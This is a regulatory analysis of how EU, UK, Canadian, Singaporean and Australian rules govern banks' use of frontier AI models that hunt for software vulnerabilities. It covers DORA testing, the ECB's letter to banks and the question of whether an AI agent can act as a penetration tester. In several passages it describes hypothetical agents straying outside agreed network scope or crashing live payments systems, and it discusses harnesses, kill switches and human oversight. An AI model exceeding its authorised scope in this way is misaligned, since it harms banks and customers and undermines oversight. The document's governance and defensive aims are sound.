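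Article 30 requires every ICT contract to cover the locations where the supplier processes data, the protection and return of that data, help during an incident, cooperation with supervisors, and the bank's right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit. It must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service, take part in the bank's advanced security tests, and keep providing the service during a transition period when the bank leaves.

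A US bank that cannot get the right to audit a model's supplier can record the gap and keep using the model, while a euro-area bank using the same model for an important function would be breaking the law. The euro-area bank can therefore tell the laboratory that it is unable to sign without that right, an argument no US bank has. The laboratory can still decide that one more European customer isn't worth the trouble. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's roundtable thought DORA, the EU law that imposes this requirement, was too prescriptive, particularly about subcontractors.

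How the rules treat the supplier depends largely on whether its vulnerability-hunting model supports a critical or important function. DORA defines this as a function whose failure would materially impair the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. A bank could argue that payments are critical but that a tool for examining payments code is not. That argument weakens as the bank relies more on the tool, and it fails if the tool can change the payments system.

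Article 28 requires each bank to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and give it to supervisors on request. The register must include minor suppliers, which the inventory in the US proposal can leave out. The bank must also have an exit strategy for services that support important functions. Before the bank signs a contract for such services, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on that supplier for other work.

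The European Banking Authority and its sister authorities for insurance and securities markets also use the registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the whole financial system. The authorities consider how much damage a large failure would do, how many important firms rely on the supplier and how easily those firms could switch. One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer, with power to demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. If the supplier ignores a recommendation, banks' own supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service. Banks can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within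 12 months of being designated.

The three authorities published their first list in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no AI laboratory. Direct oversight therefore currently covers the three cloud providers that sell access to Mythos Preview, but not the company that built it. The authorities based the list on registers that firms submitted in the spring of 2025, a year before Mythos Preview existed. They are supposed to update the list annually, so a later version could differ.

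### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's regime has a similar purpose, but ministers decide which suppliers it covers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms. Their rules, in place since 1 January 2025, require a designated supplier to manage its risks and subcontractors, test how it would cope with a severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the firms affected.

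A year later, the rules still did not apply to any company. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

The Treasury would find it hard to justify designating a laboratory just because banks use its model to look for security flaws. A week's delay in searching source code would not threaten financial stability. The case for designation is stronger if the Treasury counts everything banks do with the laboratory's models, from writing software to answering customers. A serious fault at the laboratory could affect many services at many banks on the same day, and security teams would lose their tool just when they needed it.

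### Who gets access

No rule in the United States, the EU or Britain entitles a bank to use a frontier model. The supplier chooses its customers, for reasons that may have little to do with how well a bank manages risk.

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The supplier was vetting the customer, which reverses usual due diligence. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That scale plainly fits JPMorganChase but not a small local bank.

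The small bank may still benefit indirectly. Many of the new members were vendors whose code many other organisations rely on, and a small bank's core provider could be one of them. If one company runs the same account system for hundreds of banks, fixing a flaw once fixes it for all of them. The most useful step for a small bank may be to ask its core provider whether it has run such a model on the shared software and how quickly it repairs what the model finds, though the provider might not answer. In January 2026 the American Bankers Association urged the OCC to modernise how it examines such companies, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026).

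Euro-area banks were worse off. Cyprus Mail reported in July that limits on access to the strongest models still excluded them, and that an ECB letter gave them until 31 October to plan for attacks using AI. Supervisors were asking them to prepare for attackers with tools that the banks could not run on their own systems.

The packaged version of Mythos 5 has since widened access, at least formally. But customers cannot instruct that model directly, so a euro-area bank using it would still have less access than JPMorganChase had in April. Downloadable models are available to everyone, though a bank has to secure and test them itself.

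A bank outside the United States also risks losing its model to US export controls, a risk its US competitors mostly avoid. If a laboratory could reliably check nationality, an order like the one in June could cut off banks in Frankfurt but not those in New York. A European bank that plans for this needs a second model that US export controls don't cover, or one that already runs on its own machines.

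### Many banks, few suppliers

Concentration can hurt a single bank, for example when it depends on one laboratory for both its software and its security checks. The larger concern is that most banks may choose the same one or two laboratories. None of these rules limits how many banks can rely on the same laboratory. Each bank assesses its own dependence, and choices that are reasonable for each bank can together put all of them at risk.

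The most visible risk is a simultaneous outage, as in June. An outage of this tool would probably do modest damage at first, since no payment depends on the model. The damage would be much worse if the outage coincided with a wave of attacks, because every bank would want to search its code at once and the remaining suppliers might not have the computing power to serve them.

A theft from the laboratory would be more serious. If the laboratory stored findings for 50 banks, one intrusion could expose the weak points of all 50. This is the best reason for banks to insist on short retention periods, and for supervisors to care about the supplier even though losing it would barely interrupt payments. In a warning published alongside the ECB's letter, the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, said that incidents could spread quickly through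 common technology providers and shared software, Cyprus Mail reports.

Banks that use the same model share its blind spots, and this is the hardest risk to see. Banks run much of the same commercial and open-source software. If they all examine it with one model, they will all tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, which an attacker with a different model might find within hours. Clean reports from 50 banks would look like strong evidence that the software is secure, but they would be little better than a report from one bank.

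Banks could reduce this risk by using different models or by comparing results on the software they share, which the May change to Glasswing's terms allows. A single bank has little reason to pay for a second model mainly to protect its competitors, so an industry body or a supervisor would have to push for it. Supervisors would first need to know which banks use which model. The EU's registers should give them most of that information, but US agencies propose to relax the inventory requirement that would have helped them collect it.

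## What must euro-area banks do under EU resilience law?

A euro-area bank must control a vulnerability-hunting model as it would any other software that can reach its systems. DORA's rules on risk management and testing make the bank's directors responsible for the tool, restrict its access and govern any change it makes, although they don't mention AI. The model's runs can count towards the security tests that DORA requires every year, but they can't replace the supervised attack on live systems that the most important banks must undergo. Qualified people must carry out that attack, and at large banks they must come from outside. In July 2026 the ECB also asked every bank it supervises directly for a plan to deal with AI-enabled attacks.

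### The tool as part of the bank's own technology

DORA defines an ICT asset as software or hardware in the systems that a financial firm uses. A downloadable model on a bank's own machines plainly fits. If the bank reaches a model over the internet, the model is a supplier's service, but the container, the accounts it uses and the scripts that start it are still the bank's assets. The list of findings is an "information asset", a collection of information worth protecting.

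The bank must identify all of these, record how they connect and keep the inventory up to date. A security team that tries a model on a spare server without adding it to the inventory may therefore put the bank in breach, even if the model has found nothing.

The management body, which in most banks means the board, is ultimately responsible for ICT risk. It approves the arrangements for managing that risk and sets the budget, and its members must keep their knowledge current, including through regular training. Directors don't have to approve each run of the model, but they should be able to explain which systems it may attack and who can stop it. A control function independent enough to avoid conflicts of interest must oversee ICT risk day to day, so the team that runs the model cannot be its only overseer.

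Article 9 limits access to what "legitimate and approved functions and activities" require. An account that a model uses on a test network should not also give it access to the live payments database. The article also requires banks to have networks that staff can sever or divide instantly. That rule is meant to stop an attack from spreading, but it would also help staff cut off a model that was not behaving as intended.

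If the model reaches the database anyway, the bank probably has an ICT-related incident, which DORA defines as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a system and harms data or services. An event can meet this definition even if there is no attacker. The bank must record every such incident, look for its root cause, and report major ones to its supervisor.

DORA's rules on system changes matter most if the model can write patches. A bank must ensure that every change to its systems is "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". A model that patched live software without these steps would break that rule even if the patch worked. Management must approve the process for making changes, but DORA doesn't state that a person must approve each one. A bank could try to justify automatic approval for trivial patches, but this would be much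 harder to justify for a payments system.

A bank must assess the risks of its legacy systems at least once a year, and before and after connecting new technology to them. Many banks would be tempted to use AI models on these systems first, because nobody has examined their code for years.

### Counting the model's runs as tests

All but the smallest firms must have a testing programme, and each year they must test every system that supports a critical or important function. Article 25's examples of suitable tests include vulnerability scans, analyses of open-source software, penetration tests and, "where feasible", reviews of source code. The FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, confirms that such tests apply to every firm the law covers.

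A vulnerability-hunting model can do several of these jobs, though it cannot inspect a data centre's physical security. It may also change what counts as "feasible". Having specialists read millions of lines of code was too expensive for most banks. Carlini and colleagues searched a whole operating system cheaply, which suggests that a model can do this work for far less. A bank that says it can't afford to review its payments code may now have to explain why.

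The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets more detailed requirements. According to the extracts in *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503260056*, a submission on the German parliament's lobbying register, source-code reviews must include static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. The model does both when it checks a file for possible flaws and then runs the code to try to trigger them. Banks must also track the third-party code libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical functions. The security team could use that record to decide which code the model should examine next.

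A run of the model counts as a DORA test only if independent parties carry it out. If those parties work for the bank, the bank must also avoid conflicts of interest in the test's design and execution. The developers of a payments module therefore can't run the model on their own code and call the result a DORA test. Someone independent has to choose the targets and judge the output. The matching US provision is worded less firmly.

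The bank must also prioritise, classify and remedy "all issues revealed" by its tests, and check that it has fully addressed every weakness. A conventional penetration test might produce 30 issues, while a model might produce 3,000 findings, many minor and some false. DORA can sensibly be read as not counting a false alarm as an issue, so the bank can discard it after checking. But DORA has no exemption for real flaws, however many there are. Before adding a large run to its testing programme, a bank should work out how many findings its engineers can handle.

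### How a threat-led penetration test works

The most important banks must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, unless their supervisor changes the frequency. The test is a controlled attack on the bank's live systems, using the methods of real attackers who might target it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which banks must be tested and how. It covers banks that are systemically important globally, in the EU, or in an EU country, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified.

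The authority starts the process by notifying the bank, which appoints a small control team to manage the test. For the largest euro-area banks, the authority is normally the ECB. The bank's ordinary defenders, known as the blue team, must not know a test is coming, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Within six months of the notification, the bank submits a document listing the functions the test will cover.

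An outside intelligence firm then studies the bank and proposes scenarios for how particular attackers might strike. The head of the control team chooses at least three of them. The testers, or red team, turn these into a plan that the control team and the authority must approve. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report on progress at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.

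Afterwards the testers write a report and replay the attack with the defenders so the defenders can learn from it. The bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. If the test met the rules, the authority issues an attestation, which supervisors in other EU countries can recognise.

A bank that runs a vulnerability-hunting model on a copy of its payments system has not carried out a threat-led penetration test, because the copy isn't live and the exercise doesn't test the bank's defenders.

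### Can an AI agent be the tester?

Banks that the ECB supervises directly may use only external testers for the required test, so their in-house teams cannot carry it out, however good their AI model is. Smaller banks can use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. In-house testers must have worked for the bank or its group's technology company for at least 12 months.

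The table compares the main requirements for an external testing team with what an AI agent could offer. The answers in the right-hand column are interpretations of the rules, which don't discuss AI.

| Requirement for external testers | Could an AI agent meet it alone? |
|---|---|
| A manager with at least five years' experience of penetration and red-team testing, and two more testers with at least two years each | No, because the rule counts the experience of staff |
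| Detailed CVs, copies of certifications and five references | No, though the firm using the agent could supply them for its people |
| Insurance against misconduct and negligence | No, because the insurance covers the firm |
| Accreditation, or adherence to a formal code of conduct or ethical framework | Arguable |
| Skill in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Yes |
| Skill in social engineering, physical break-ins and explaining the results | Partly |

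The fourth row is the only formal requirement the agent might plausibly meet, since its developer could claim that the model follows a published ethical framework. Even for human testers, it is unclear what satisfies this requirement. In June 2024 somebody asked the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, whether following industry standards could replace formal certification. EIOPA's *DORA 100* lists the question as "Rejected".

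In unusual circumstances, a bank that can't find fully qualified external testers may hire others if it takes measures against the added risk and records them. This exception would help a bank hire a team whose manager had four years' experience. It wouldn't let the bank replace the team with software, because the Commission's explanation of the exception refers to "persons" and DORA's own requirements for insurance and expertise still apply.

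An AI agent can therefore assist a qualified team but cannot be the tester. Letting it assist makes sense because the test is supposed to imitate real attackers, who already use AI. The rules also allow one scenario to involve a threat that has not yet appeared, which could be an attacker with a better model than any known criminal group has.

Secrecy and deletion rules make it hard, though, for testers to use a model that runs on an AI laboratory's servers. Only the control team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence firm and the authority may know about the test, but laboratory staff who review flagged sessions could learn of a secret attack on a named bank. Testers must also securely delete any passwords they capture, which they can't do if the laboratory keeps its own logs. Running a downloadable model on the testers' own machines would avoid both problems, though that model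 might be less capable.

The Commission warns that tests on live systems can cause crashes, lost data and interrupted services even when humans run them. It forbids testers to include systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation. Unlike the ban on disrupting critical functions, this ban isn't limited to intentional acts, so an agent that followed a forgotten connection into another bank's network would put its operators in breach even if they hadn't intended it. Weekly reports are also far too infrequent for a tool that can try hundreds of attacks overnight.

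The authority can deal with much of this when it reviews the test plan. It could reasonably insist that a human tester approve each exploit before the agent uses it on a live system, and that the agent's network access end at the agreed boundary.

### The Systemic Risk Board's warning

These rules all predate Mythos Preview. On 7 July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning about what models like it could do to the financial system, and the ECB sent its letter to banks the same day. The ESRB had already raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

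The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (ESRB, 2026) focuses mostly on time. Researchers used to find serious flaws fairly rarely, and software makers often had 90 days to patch one before it became public. Experts needed days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. The ESRB believes that frontier models can now do this in minutes or hours and will also find many more flaws.

Banks normally test a patch before installing it. If dozens of critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to choose between leaving systems exposed and testing less thoroughly. DORA limits the second option by requiring banks to test every change, although a bank can decide how much testing each change needs. The same problem arises when a bank's own model finds many flaws at once.

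The ESRB expects frontier models to help defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years. In the meantime, it thinks attackers will gain more because they don't have to keep payments running while they work. It doesn't quantify the difference. Later events support its view of the models' skill, most clearly the AI Security Institute's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the test network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. US banks' experience is mixed evidence on that question, since they found many flaws before attackers did but needed extra staff to fix them.

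The ESRB is concerned about two other imbalances. First, large institutions can afford specialists that small ones can't, and a weak institution can endanger those connected to it. Second, the leading AI developers are outside the EU, so the ESRB asks policymakers for measures to give the EU "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It doesn't want access limited to certain kinds of institution or certain countries, because that would divide the single market.

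The warning itself places no legal duties on banks. The ESRB asks authorities to reflect the risks in their supervision and plans to reassess the situation every quarter. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, supported the warning in a press release, according to the law firm CMS's *ESRB*. They also promised to clarify what they expect of financial firms, but appear not to have done so by early December.

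### The ECB's letter to chief executives

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of every bank that the ECB supervises directly. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported that these include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Groups that were already using Mythos in New York therefore also had to explain their defences to the ECB.

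Buch asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October 2026, with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines. In the short term, banks should:

- speed up the discovery and patching of flaws, starting with systems that face the internet
- improve monitoring and detection, including with AI
- check that their oversight of suppliers suits the new conditions.

The longer-term measures are more expensive. They include replacing software that its makers no longer support, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and practising recovery from fast, large-scale attacks. Buch also wants banks to share information about flaws and fixes through secure channels.

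The letter allows banks to use vulnerability-hunting models but doesn't require them to. In an annex of actions for banks to consider, Buch says AI-based tools "could" complement ordinary vulnerability scanning where appropriate. A bank should thoroughly assess a tool's benefits and risks before deploying it, then use it with adequate safeguards, human oversight and robust risk management. For AI defences more generally, she asks for "appropriate governance, validation and human oversight".

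These conditions are brief, and the letter doesn't define "validation" or explain how closely a person must watch the tool. But it clearly requires the assessment before deployment. US guidance on model risk lets a bank use an ordinary model before validating it if the need is urgent. Buch mentions no such exception, even though her letter is about urgency. A bank in a hurry could start with a short assessment and a narrow task, such as reading the source code of one application, and do a fuller assessment before letting the model attack anything.

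Buch also asks banks to review their risk appetite frameworks and to cover the risks from their own use of these models. A bank might set a limit of zero on model runs that leave the test network, and cap the number of days a confirmed critical flaw can stay open on a live system.

In the letter, Buch mostly writes of what the ECB "expects" and names no penalty for a weak plan, though American Banker called it an order. The binding duties come from DORA, which also obliges banks to give supervisors complete information on their ICT risk when asked. A bank that ignored the request could therefore be in breach. Choosing different measures from those in the annex would not put a bank in breach for that reason alone.

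### Relief from other work, and the plans so far

Buch offered banks some time in return. The ECB moved its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It will consider changes to on-site inspections and other reviews case by case, and may adjust the timing of fixes it had asked for in less urgent areas. This relief is more selective than the pause in some US cyber examinations that spring. Banks must still fix, without delay, any open weaknesses that supervisors have found in the areas the letter covers.

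Each bank's plan goes to its joint supervisory team, which will discuss it with the bank and monitor progress. The ECB will also compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. On 9 November the ECB was still assessing the plans, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for euro-area finance ministers. More than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, but the paper gives no figure for security testing.

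Later that month, the ECB (2026) announced that its supervisory priorities would focus on banks' operational as well as financial resilience. Its latest annual review had found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

A minor deficiency may be enough to put a bank in the 92% group, so the poor scores are more worrying. Both figures are relevant to whether a bank is ready for an AI tool, though neither measures how well banks control such tools. A bank with an incomplete inventory doesn't know what is connected to its test network, and one with loose access controls can't be sure what the model's account can access. A bank with either weakness should fix it before letting a model attack anything, but it could safely have the model read source code in the meantime.

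### The AI Act and the ECB's rules on capital models

The EU's AI Act adds little for a bank that only uses such a tool. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that develop them. A bank faces substantial duties mainly when it uses AI for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding whether a person is creditworthy. The list does not include finding software flaws. It does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act's 2024 text also requires any organisation using AI to make sure the staff involved understand it well enough, which a competent security team should manage easily.

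A bank that builds its own product around a model and sells it to others could take on a developer's duties. For other banks, the Act may matter more through supervision. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028 include cooperating with the authorities that enforce the Act and holding workshops on how selected banks use generative AI.

The ECB's guide to internal models doesn't apply either, although it has a section on machine learning. The guide covers models that banks use, with the ECB's permission, to calculate how much capital they must hold against risks such as unpaid loans, which a vulnerability-hunting model doesn't do. Banks also can't feed its findings into their own models of cyber losses to calculate required capital, because since 2025 EU banks have had to use a standard formula for operational risk.

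## How do supervisors in Britain, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region treat the same tool?

British and Canadian guidance on model risk is broad enough to cover a vulnerability-hunting model, whereas the US agencies exclude such models from theirs. Singapore and Australia control the tool mainly through binding rules on information security and disruption to critical services. The main texts predate Mythos Preview.

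### Britain's wider definition of a model

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into output. The US definition is similar but requires the output to be a quantitative estimate, while the PRA also accepts qualitative output. A written report of a memory error in a payments program could therefore count as a model's output under the PRA's definition but not under the US one.

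Language models produce text by calculating probabilities, so a bank would have a weak argument that software which reads code and writes prose is not a "quantitative method". The PRA also told banks in October 2025 that SS1/23 applies to models that use AI and machine learning, according to the slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025).

SS1/23 covers models that inform business decisions, which the PRA says include decisions about general operations and any others relevant to a bank's safety and soundness. Deciding which security flaw in the payments system to fix first surely qualifies. A bank that was only testing the tool and acted on none of its findings would have a better case for lighter treatment, although the PRA wants the bank's inventory to include models still under development.

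A bank should consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 even to a conventional, rule-based scanner if the scanner is complex and has a material effect on business decisions. Simpler scanners still need documented controls.

### Which British banks SS1/23 covers

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) defines models broadly but applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements for credit, market or counterparty risk. For these firms, the principles apply to all models that inform business decisions, including those they buy.

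Two banks might run the same vulnerability-hunting model on similar payments software, but SS1/23 would cover only the one with permission to model the risk of its mortgages, even though that permission has nothing to do with security. The largest UK banks generally have this permission, but many smaller ones do not. JD Supra reports that the PRA thinks firms outside the scope, including UK branches of foreign banks, may find the text "useful".

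SS1/23 has been in effect since May 2024. Like other supervisory statements, it is not binding, but a large British bank would need a stronger justification for leaving the tool out of its model inventory than a US bank, which can cite a footnote.

### What a covered bank should do with the tool

The bank should first enter the tool in its inventory, with its intended use, its actual use, its limitations and the conditions under which it should perform acceptably. Comparing intended and actual use matters for this tool because a security team might get approval to search source code and then, after some good results, start using the model on test networks.

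Next the bank rates the tool for materiality and complexity. A frontier model should score high for complexity, because the PRA's factors include the use of unstructured data and how hard a model's behaviour is to predict. At the October 2025 roundtable, the PRA reported that some banks' inventories listed AI models as low complexity even though the banks' own policies rated them at least medium. It also warned that a technique that looks minor in one application can become material when a bank uses it in many applications.

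A named senior manager takes overall responsibility for model risk, and the board should challenge the output of the most material models. Validators need much the same expertise and standing as in the US guidance.

Validation is hardest when the model comes from a vendor. The PRA wants a bank to satisfy itself that the vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards. It also wants the bank to validate its own use of the model and compare the model's performance with the bank's own results. A bank using an AI laboratory's model will find it much easier to arrange its own tests than to get proof of the laboratory's validation.

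The British subsidiary of an international group may rely on its parent's validation if the parent's framework and standards are in line with SS1/23. But because US guidance doesn't call for treating the tool as a model, a New York parent could have tested it thoroughly only as security software. The London subsidiary would then have to show that those tests were equivalent, or do its own.

At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held in late 2025, several participants from banks thought that the usual approach to validation, which relies on understanding a model's inner workings, would not be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. They preferred more testing and monitoring, and limits on what the whole system could do.

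Similarly, the PRA warns in its slides that six months between checks may be too long for an AI model that changes as it runs. A supplier's update can also change a model between checks. The PRA suggests measurable triggers for repeating validation, an approved fallback model and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. It also suggests tracking small changes, since several that look immaterial can add up to a material one.

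### Impact tolerances

Britain's rules on operational resilience apply to more banks than SS1/23 and are binding. Under the PRA's rulebook, a bank must identify its important business services, those whose disruption could threaten the bank's safety and soundness or the stability of the financial system. It must also set an impact tolerance for each service, which is the most disruption it could tolerate. The tolerance must include a length of time and can include other measures. The PRA explains the rules in its supervisory statement SS1/21. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has parallel rules that focus on harm to customers and markets.

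Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required banks to be able to stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruption. An agent that tests a live payments system can interrupt payments, which are usually an important business service. The search for flaws is not itself an important business service, because no customer receives it.

Suppose a bank has set a tolerance of six hours for disruption to customers' outgoing payments. At noon its security team lets an agent test the live system. The agent discovers that a malformed message crashes the program that queues payments, and sends several more to confirm the flaw. Staff stop the agent within 15 minutes. But some payments are half-processed, and restarting the system at once might pay some people twice. Staff have to check the records first, which keeps payments down until seven in the evening, an hour beyond the tolerance.

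The kill switch worked in this example, but the bank still exceeded its tolerance because repairing the records took far longer than stopping the agent. Before testing a live service, a bank should therefore find out how long it would take to recover from the worst thing the agent could do. If recovery would take longer than the tolerance allows, the agent should work on a copy of the service.

The amount of business a disruption affects can matter more than how long it lasts. Regulation Tomorrow (2025), summarising practices that British regulators had observed, reported that the most mature firms consider the value and volume of affected business as well as time. A two-hour payments outage that might be tolerable on a quiet Sunday could exceed a limit on the number of late payments on a day when many employers pay wages.

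A bank that exceeds a tolerance once doesn't automatically breach the PRA's rule, which concerns its ability to stay within the tolerance. But if the bank could not recover in time from a test whose timing and target it chose, a supervisor would reasonably doubt that it could recover in time from an attack.

### What British authorities have said since April 2026

In a joint statement on frontier AI in May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury asked firms to sort, prioritise and repair flaws faster and on a larger scale, using automation where appropriate, while limiting the operational risks. They said firms should also "consider" AI-enabled defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks. The statement permits vulnerability-hunting models but does not require them, and it is not meant to create new expectations.

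Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 9 July that many firms were already using the latest AI models available to them to strengthen their defences, including by finding flaws. Six weeks earlier he had said that UK banks had not yet worked out access to Mythos, so many were probably using other models. His letter gives no names or numbers, because information about individual firms is confidential.

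Bailey also argues in his letter that faster and more complex attacks make the "severe but plausible" scenarios used to test impact tolerances more demanding. A bank that passed its own tests in 2025 may therefore need harsher ones, even if its systems have not changed. He also warns that patching many more flaws could cause outages even without an attacker.

The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) advises firms to plan for this as a lasting condition, not a brief surge. The Bank was also considering whether systems that support critical services need stronger recovery arrangements. Possibilities include a "bare metal rebuild", in which a system is reinstalled from scratch in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. The Bank had attackers in mind, but either arrangement would also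 help after a bank's own agent had damaged a system.

On 19 November, the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk, the most relevant British text for a bank's own use of the tool. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes them. The regulators accept that firms may use AI to look for weaknesses, but caution that advanced systems can give different results when they repeat an assessment, so firms need to validate the output. Human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes".

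Having an engineer approve every patch may not be enough to meet that last condition. If the engineer has never rejected or delayed a patch, the bank may have trouble showing that the review can change anything. A record of rejected findings and patches would help.

The regulators also encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which updates software without interrupting the service. This is compatible with their call for meaningful oversight if staff approve the kinds of patch that may be installed automatically and keep the power to stop them.

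These practices are not binding and are outside the regulators' formal expectations. On the same day, the regulators opened a consultation, running until 26 February 2027, on broader cyber guidance. That guidance would explain how existing rules apply to cyber risk without adding new ones, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

The FCA has warned that firms' controls cannot keep up with the weaknesses that AI exposes (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Financial News reports that 64% named the handling and patching of flaws as the area where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management's attention. The survey measured expectations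 and attention, so it doesn't show how many banks use such tools or how well they control them.

The Bank will also include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience. It is updating CBEST, its framework for security tests that imitate real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do. Business Quarter mentions a separate December exercise on how the authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once.

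Since July, banks with access to advanced models have been able to compare notes with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre in a forum that the Bank of England runs. The Bank's article *Frontier AI* covers the design of harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and limits what it can do. The harness is probably the most important thing for a bank to get right, because a bank can't retrain Mythos but can decide which commands the harness will pass on.

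British officials differ in how much they trust the existing framework. In late June Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, signalled a need for rules tailored to AI. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, according to teiss, and she thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. In November the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that the response "shouldn't always be more rules". The November edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds support to Breeden's view, noting that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents.

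### Canada's guideline from May 2027

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under E-23, a model applies assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning, to process input data and generate results. The results don't have to be numbers, so a vulnerability-hunting model fits this definition more easily than the US or British one.

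E-23 also covers more institutions than SS1/23. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, whether or not they use their own models to calculate capital. A small Canadian bank that ran the tool would be covered, though OSFI expects a bank's effort to match its size and the model's risk.

The guideline covers a model's design, review, deployment, monitoring and retirement. Banks should rate each model's risk, with autonomy as one factor, as in the OCC's framework. Reviewers should be independent of the developers, so if a Canadian bank rents a model from a US laboratory, someone at the bank outside the team running the model should examine how it performs there.

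OSFI warned large banks about frontier AI in July 2026, ten months before E-23 takes effect. Other OSFI guidelines already apply, including B-13 on technology and cyber risk, which took effect in January 2024. Under B-13, OSFI expects institutions to assess their systems regularly for vulnerabilities, rank what they find and run exercises such as penetration tests. The model can help with all of these tasks, and B-13's expectations on access apply to the accounts it uses.

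OSFI's guidelines are not statutes, but OSFI can consider poor adherence when it rates an institution, and a worse rating brings closer supervision. OSFI has not promised to refrain from criticism based on E-23, so the difference between Canadian guidance and law may matter less to a bank than the difference between SR 26-2 and the US security standards.

### Singapore's draft on AI and its four-hour limit

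The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft covers AI in general, including generative AI and AI agents, so it would apply whether or not the tool counts as a "model". A bank would list its uses of AI and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. It would then apply proportionate controls, including testing before deployment, human oversight and monitoring. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the guidelines. The final wording may differ, and the guidelines would not bind banks in the way that a MAS notice does.

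MAS's binding notice on technology risk is much older and more dangerous for a careless operator. It allows each of a bank's critical systems no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. Unlike in Britain, the regulator sets the limit, and outages count toward it cumulatively. If a payments system has already been down for three hours since January, an agent that crashes it for 90 minutes in June puts the bank over the limit.

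MAS's non-binding technology guidelines, on the other hand, recommend penetration tests on live systems, with proper safeguards, because tests on a copy are less accurate. A bank can follow both texts by testing at quiet times, in a scheduled maintenance window if possible, and by barring the agent from exploits that might crash the system. That bar is harder to guarantee when the agent has more autonomy.

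### Australia's binding standards

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) relies on two legally binding prudential standards. They apply whether or not the tool is a model, and they contain no special rules for AI agents.

CPS 234, the information security standard, dates from July 2019. It requires a bank to test its security controls systematically, and to test more often when threats and vulnerabilities change faster. A yearly test that was adequate in 2024 is harder to defend when attackers can use frontier AI to find new flaws in hours. A bank could respond by running a vulnerability-hunting model every week.

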